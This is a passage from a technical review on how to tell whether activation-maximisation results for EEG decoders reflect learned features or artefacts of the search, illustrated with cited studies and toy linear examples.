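Researchers would have to decide how to display the recordings. A spectrum would make a rhythm easy to see but hide the timing of a sleep spindle, while a trace would do the opposite. The results would therefore depend on the display as well as the optimised input. A group without references would show how well people do with simple assumptions, such as always choosing the window with the larger waves. For the covering task, researchers could replace part of a recording with another piece of real recording, as Semenkov and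 colleagues did.

The results of Feather and colleagues suggest using other decoders in place of people. If a separately trained decoder does not recognise an optimised window, the pattern is probably peculiar to the first decoder. Agreement between the decoders is weaker evidence, because two decoders trained on the same recordings can learn the same shortcut. Two sex classifiers might both respond to a heartbeat. With images, researchers could also check that other networks' judgements tracked those of people, but for EEG there may be no human judgements to compare.

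Automatic labelling is harder to transfer. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that specialised fields such as medical imaging may lack good enough image and text generators, and EEG could well have the same problem.

The theorems apply to decoders unchanged because they do not depend on what the input represents. The layer-by-layer comparison of Geirhos and colleagues also needs no human viewer, but its score could be unstable. In the early layers of an EEG decoder, two windows from the same class may be hardly more alike than windows from different classes. If r(same) is 0.31, r(diff) is 0.30 and r(opt) is 0.28, the score is −2, although the three correlations are almost equal. It would be safer to report the correlations themselves and how much they vary between recordings.

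## Checks that separate a learned feature from an artefact of the search

Suppose a search on an EEG decoder returns a 7 Hz rhythm over the back of the head. The decoder may have learned this rhythm from its training recordings, or the rhythm may come from the penalty, the starting noise or an accidental response to signals absent from those recordings. Researchers can test for each possibility, but no single test covers them all. The decoder with weights (1, −2), whose second channel records only interference, is useful for checking these tests because we know in advance what a good test should show.

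### Planting a known signal

When researchers simulate recordings, they know which feature separates the classes. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023), in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, used simulated EEG to compare twelve gradient-based methods, such as saliency maps, that explain a decoder's response to individual recordings. They placed sources in a model of the head, calculated how the activity would spread to 62 electrodes, and added noise. They trained networks to classify brief waves that differed mainly in timing, bursts that differed in frequency, and sources in the left or right hemisphere.

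For each method, they measured how well the explanation matched the planted signal, then repeated the test after randomising the network's weights and, separately, the labels. An explanation that hardly changes after randomisation cannot show what the network has learned. Saliency maps often found the planted signal but stayed similar after both kinds of randomisation, possibly because they partly follow strong activity in the recording regardless of how the network uses it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divide the network's output among the input values, did best overall. GradCAM, which uses the activations of a late layer, was good at finding the right electrodes but imprecise about time.

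The study did not test activation maximisation, but the same design would work for it:

1. Simulate recordings with a known difference between the classes, and train a decoder on them.
2. Run the search for each class with the same penalty and parameterisation as for the real decoder.
3. Measure how much of the optimised input's power lies in the planted frequency band, or how closely its scalp distribution matches the planted one.
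4. Repeat the search on a copy of the decoder with random weights, and on one trained with shuffled labels.

If the search also returns a smooth, EEG-like spectrum for a network with random weights, training did not produce that spectrum. The frequency task could also reveal repetition, because each one-second window contained a single burst of 400 to 600 milliseconds. An optimised input with the rhythm throughout would clearly differ from the data.

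The score of an optimised input depends on what it is compared with. In the two-channel example, the planted pattern is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the optimised input is 0.45 for the L2 ball, 0 for the L1 ball, 0.71 for separate channel limits and 1 for the covariance constraint. The L2 result matches the planted pattern poorly, although it matches the decoder's weights perfectly. A simulation should therefore score the match to the pattern and the match to the weights separately.

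Simulated EEG lacks many of the artefacts in real recordings, and a decoder trained on it may behave differently from the one a researcher wants to understand. Randomising the weights also works on the real decoder, but it shows only that the optimised input depends on training, which is also true of the weight of −2 on the interference channel.

### Many random starts

A single optimised input can contain leftover starting noise that looks like part of the result. Roxlo and Reece (*Opening the black box of neural nets*, 2018) dealt with this by running many searches. They trained a network to recognise particle collisions that produce the stop, a hypothetical partner of the top quark. The network received 19 numbers per collision, including the momentum and direction of several particles. Each search started from random values and ended once the chosen neuron's activation passed a threshold.

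If a neuron ignores an input, the gradient for that input is zero, so the input keeps its starting distribution across the searches, while inputs the neuron uses shift or cluster. To decide which inputs to plot, Roxlo and Reece replaced one input at a time with its value from another collision and measured how much the activation changed. For one neuron, the five most influential inputs scored between 0.11 and 0.41, and the sixth scored 0.02.

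The plots can still suggest a sharp limit where the neuron has none. In a toy problem with two inputs, x and y, one neuron responded roughly to x + y. With a stopping threshold of 1, searches that start below it move until x + y = 1, while those that start above it stay where they are. The end points therefore form a dense line, but the neuron's response rises smoothly across it, and a different threshold would move the line.

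For EEG, researchers could compare how much each channel or frequency varies across the starting signals with how much it varies across the optimised signals. An L2 penalty shrinks even the values that the decoder ignores, so they would have to account for its effect, which they could measure by repeating the search with the decoder's gradient set to zero.

Searches from different starting points can agree on a feature that the decoder did not learn from data. For example, if a sensor recorded only zeros during training but kept its random initial weight of 3, its value rises in every search. The search can also miss values that the decoder uses only weakly, because they may hardly change before the search reaches the threshold.

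### Distance from real recordings

The Mahalanobis distance, which the car-engine study used, requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix. If there are fewer recordings than values in each recording, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so researchers must add a little variance in every direction. The amount they add largely determines how unusual an unfamiliar pattern appears. Even an input at a typical distance may not be a map of the signal, as the L1 result in the two-channel example showed.

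Another check is to find the real recordings closest to the optimised input. Comparing raw values works badly when each recording has many values. If a MEG window has 7,650 independent values of equal spread, two real windows are typically √(2 × 7,650), or about 124, standard deviations apart. A flat signal is only about 87 from each of them, so it would seem more typical than a real recording. The optimised input should therefore be about as far from real recordings as they are from each other.

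Fel and colleagues measured the distance between optimised images and photographs of the same class in the intermediate layers of a network. For an ordinary vision transformer, the distance was 1,097 for images with a fixed spectrum and 1,817 for images made with the older Fourier method. They left out methods that use a generative model, because such a prior pulls images towards real photographs and would shorten the distance automatically. The same objection applies in part to their own constraint, the fixed spectrum, so a short distance may show that the constraint worked without showing that the image explains the network.

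Researchers can also train a classifier to tell real recordings from optimised ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) recommends this approach for comparing any two sets of samples. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on new examples should be about 50%. With 400 test examples, the standard deviation due to chance is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be clear evidence that the sets differ.

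A classifier can almost always tell optimised images from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained one that did this with 99.49% accuracy. They built it into a network as a switch, so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a donut when they maximised it. Even convincing generated images can be detected. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) reports nearly 100% accuracy in telling real faces from generated ones, because the generator leaves small artefacts.

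Failing the test therefore does not show that the interesting part of an optimised input is wrong. The 2026 study examines how much information a classifier must lose before it can no longer tell real images from fake ones. Researchers could do something similar with EEG by reducing both sets to the feature they want to interpret, such as the scalp distribution of 7 Hz power, and training the classifier again. If it still separates them easily, the feature itself is unrealistic. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) already trained detectors for altered EEG, using equal numbers of normal recordings and recordings altered to mislead a decoder.

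### Responses of a second decoder

To check whether a pattern is peculiar to one decoder, researchers can run the optimised input through a second, separately trained decoder, as the results of Feather and colleagues suggest. They then compare the output with the second decoder's outputs for real recordings.

In the two-channel example, testing an input on a second decoder can expose accidental weights, but it cannot distinguish a signal from interference that every good decoder has to cancel. Suppose the silent sensor has a weight of 3 in the first decoder and −1 in the second. The input (1, −2, 3) scores 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 in the first but only 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 in the second, so much of the original score came from an accidental weight. But both decoders learned the same weight of −2 for the interference channel, so the input (0, −1, 0) scores 2 in both.

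The result also depends on the second network. When Fel and colleagues tested the fixed-spectrum images made for a vision transformer, different classifiers put between 48% and 84% of them in the intended class. It is therefore better to use several networks, preferably with different architectures and trained on data from different people.

Even if an optimised input also activates a second decoder, it may not reflect a meaningful feature. Small alterations designed to mislead one EEG decoder can also mislead another, according to the review *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020). *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020) found that whether these alterations transfer between decoders trained on different people depends on the task.

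### Training a new network on optimised inputs

If optimised inputs contain what a decoder has learned, another network should be able to learn the task from them. Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Realistic Patterns from Visually Unrealistic Stimuli*, tried this as a way to share medical data without exposing patients' recordings. They trained a classifier on real data, then trained a generator to produce varied inputs that strongly activated a randomly chosen class. They labelled each input with the classifier's probability for every class. Finally, they trained a new student network only on these inputs and tested it on real data.

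On handwritten digits, a student with the same architecture as the original classifier reached 98.64%. Other students did worse:

| Student | Trained on real digits | Trained on optimised inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller convolutional network | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fully connected network | 98.3% | 81.1% |
| Random forest | 96.8% | 30.8% |
| Support vector machine | 94.4% | 40.0% |

The optimised inputs looked nothing like digits, even beside the closest real examples, but they contained far more useful information than random images. A student network trained on 1,000 optimised inputs reached 93%, compared with 20% for one trained on 1,000 random images labelled by the same classifier. Other kinds of student did less well with the optimised inputs, which suggests that a network can use this information best if its structure resembles the original's.

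For sleep staging, the inputs were the relative power in 30 frequency bands on two EEG channels. Nikolaidis and colleagues measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Student models reached 0.70 with ordinary optimised inputs, 0.77 when the search also suppressed features that identified individual patients, and 0.83 with real data. The test recordings came from only two patients, and the result may not extend to raw EEG, where a search has many more ways to produce unrealistic signals.

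Success in this test is weak evidence that any single input resembles the data. In the two-channel example, the input (0, −1) has a score of 2 and (1, −1) has a score of 3. A linear student can learn from (0, −1) that the second weight is −2, and then from (1, −1) that the first is 1. It then decodes real recordings perfectly, although neither input shows where the signal is. If the original decoder relied on heartbeats, the student would probably learn to do the same.

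### Returning to the data

The claim "the decoder uses a 7 Hz rhythm at the back of the head" is about real recordings, so researchers have to test it on real recordings. They can measure the rhythm, for example as 7 Hz power at the electrode O1, in recordings they did not use to train the decoder or form the hypothesis. They then check whether this measure differs between the classes and whether it predicts the decoder's output.

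Roxlo and Reece did something similar with what they call "caveman variables", crude formulas based on the clusters in their plots. The plots suggested that one neuron detected collisions with a lot of missing momentum and two particles pointing away from it. A formula using only five of the 19 inputs reproduced the neuron's activations reasonably well, and even a weighted sum of the five was a fairly good approximation. So although the interpretation came from artificial inputs, it also described how the neuron responded to whole collisions from the simulation.

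A feature that predicts the decoder's output may only accompany what the decoder uses, so the next step is to remove the feature from the recordings and run the unchanged decoder again. For example, in *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) added a coloured patch to every benign image in a skin-lesion training set. The classifier was 99% accurate on new images when the benign ones had patches, and 51% accurate when none did. Without patches, it classified only 4% of the benign images correctly.

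Measuring and removing a feature are most informative together:

| | Accuracy falls after removal | Accuracy stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feature differs between classes | The decoder probably uses it as a signal | The decoder ignores it, or other features carry the same information |
| Feature does not differ between classes | It may cancel interference or matter only in combination with something else | It is probably an artefact of the search |

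Channel 2 in the linear example belongs in the bottom left, because the decoder needs it to cancel interference. The top right is probably common in sex classification, where every frequency band carries some of the same information, so researchers would have to remove several bands together.

Removal can also reduce accuracy by making the recording unlike the decoder's training data. Filtering out 7 Hz leaves a gap in the spectrum that no real recording has. A control should remove a similar amount of activity from a neighbouring band. Alternatively, researchers can replace the removed activity with real activity, as in the speech-decoding study. This is safer than using white noise, as in the MEG age study.

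### Features that matter when they are absent

When a person moves a hand, a rhythm of around 10 Hz over the motor cortex weakens, so a decoder can recognise movement by this drop. Suppose its score for movement is 3 − a², where a is the rhythm's amplitude. Maximising the score reduces a to zero, so the optimised input contains no 10 Hz rhythm even though the decoder depends on it. The optimised input for a decoder that ignored 10 Hz activity would also lack the rhythm if the search penalised the input's size.

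Hesse and colleagues call this an encoded absence, which a unit can learn if it receives positive input from some features and has a negative weight for another. They recommend searching for the input that minimises the output as well as the one that maximises it. For the movement decoder, minimising would produce a 10 Hz rhythm as strong as the constraint allows. The search must not start from a flat signal, because the gradient of −a² is zero there. For a hidden unit with a rectifier, the search should minimise the value before the rectifier, because the rectifier turns every negative value into zero.

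With only two classes, researchers can get the same information by maximising the difference between the logits in each direction. The rhythm then appears in the optimised input for "rest". Starting the optimisation from many random inputs can also help, because the 10 Hz power would fall further from its starting level than the penalty alone would explain.

To find out whether image networks rely on the absence of features, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer and inserted a small patch into a corner. In the network VGG19, a random patch reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, so the disruption itself had little effect. The kind of patch that activated the channel least reduced it to 0.94. Some channels responded to features of one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed, which helps the network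 tell the breeds apart.

Removing a feature does not reveal that a network relies on its absence if the input already lacks it. In the skin-lesion experiment, Hesse and colleagues also trained a network not to use the coloured patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It correctly classified 88% of malignant images without a patch, but only 17% after they added one, so it still treated the patch's absence as evidence of malignancy. For the movement decoder, the equivalent test would add 10 Hz activity recorded at rest to recordings of movement and check whether the decoder stops detecting the movement.

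### The same data, two architectures

Even a feature that passes these tests may describe only one way of solving the task. Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues trained two networks on EEG from 26 people who were looking at pictures of wood, a flower or an apple. EEGNet, which has separate filters for time and for electrodes, classified 52% of trials correctly, and ResNet, an architecture designed for images, classified 53% correctly, compared with 33% expected by chance.

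EEGNet and ResNet both relied mainly on the first 0.3 seconds after the picture appeared. But EEGNet's saliency maps highlighted electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual cortex, while ResNet's highlighted central electrodes. With GradCAM, ResNet's important electrodes were at the back and the front. Someone who had trained only one network or used only one method could have reached a different conclusion about where the brain distinguishes the pictures.

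Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with the strength of the average EEG response. With GradCAM in an early layer, EEGNet scored 0.72 and ResNet 0.63, which they took as a sign that EEGNet's features are easier to interpret. But with saliency maps, ResNet scored slightly higher, at 0.41 to EEGNet's 0.39. A high score is not evidence that the map is correct, because a decoder may use a weak signal that differs between the pictures and ignore a strong response that is the same for all of them. The researchers accept that a network with a low score may have learned something relevant that does not appear in the average.

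Saliency maps explain individual recordings, but optimised inputs could differ between architectures in the same way. To test whether the networks really use different electrodes, researchers could remove the central ones from the recordings and run both networks again. If only ResNet became less accurate, the difference would be real. If both lost about the same amount of accuracy, the saliency maps would be exaggerating the difference.
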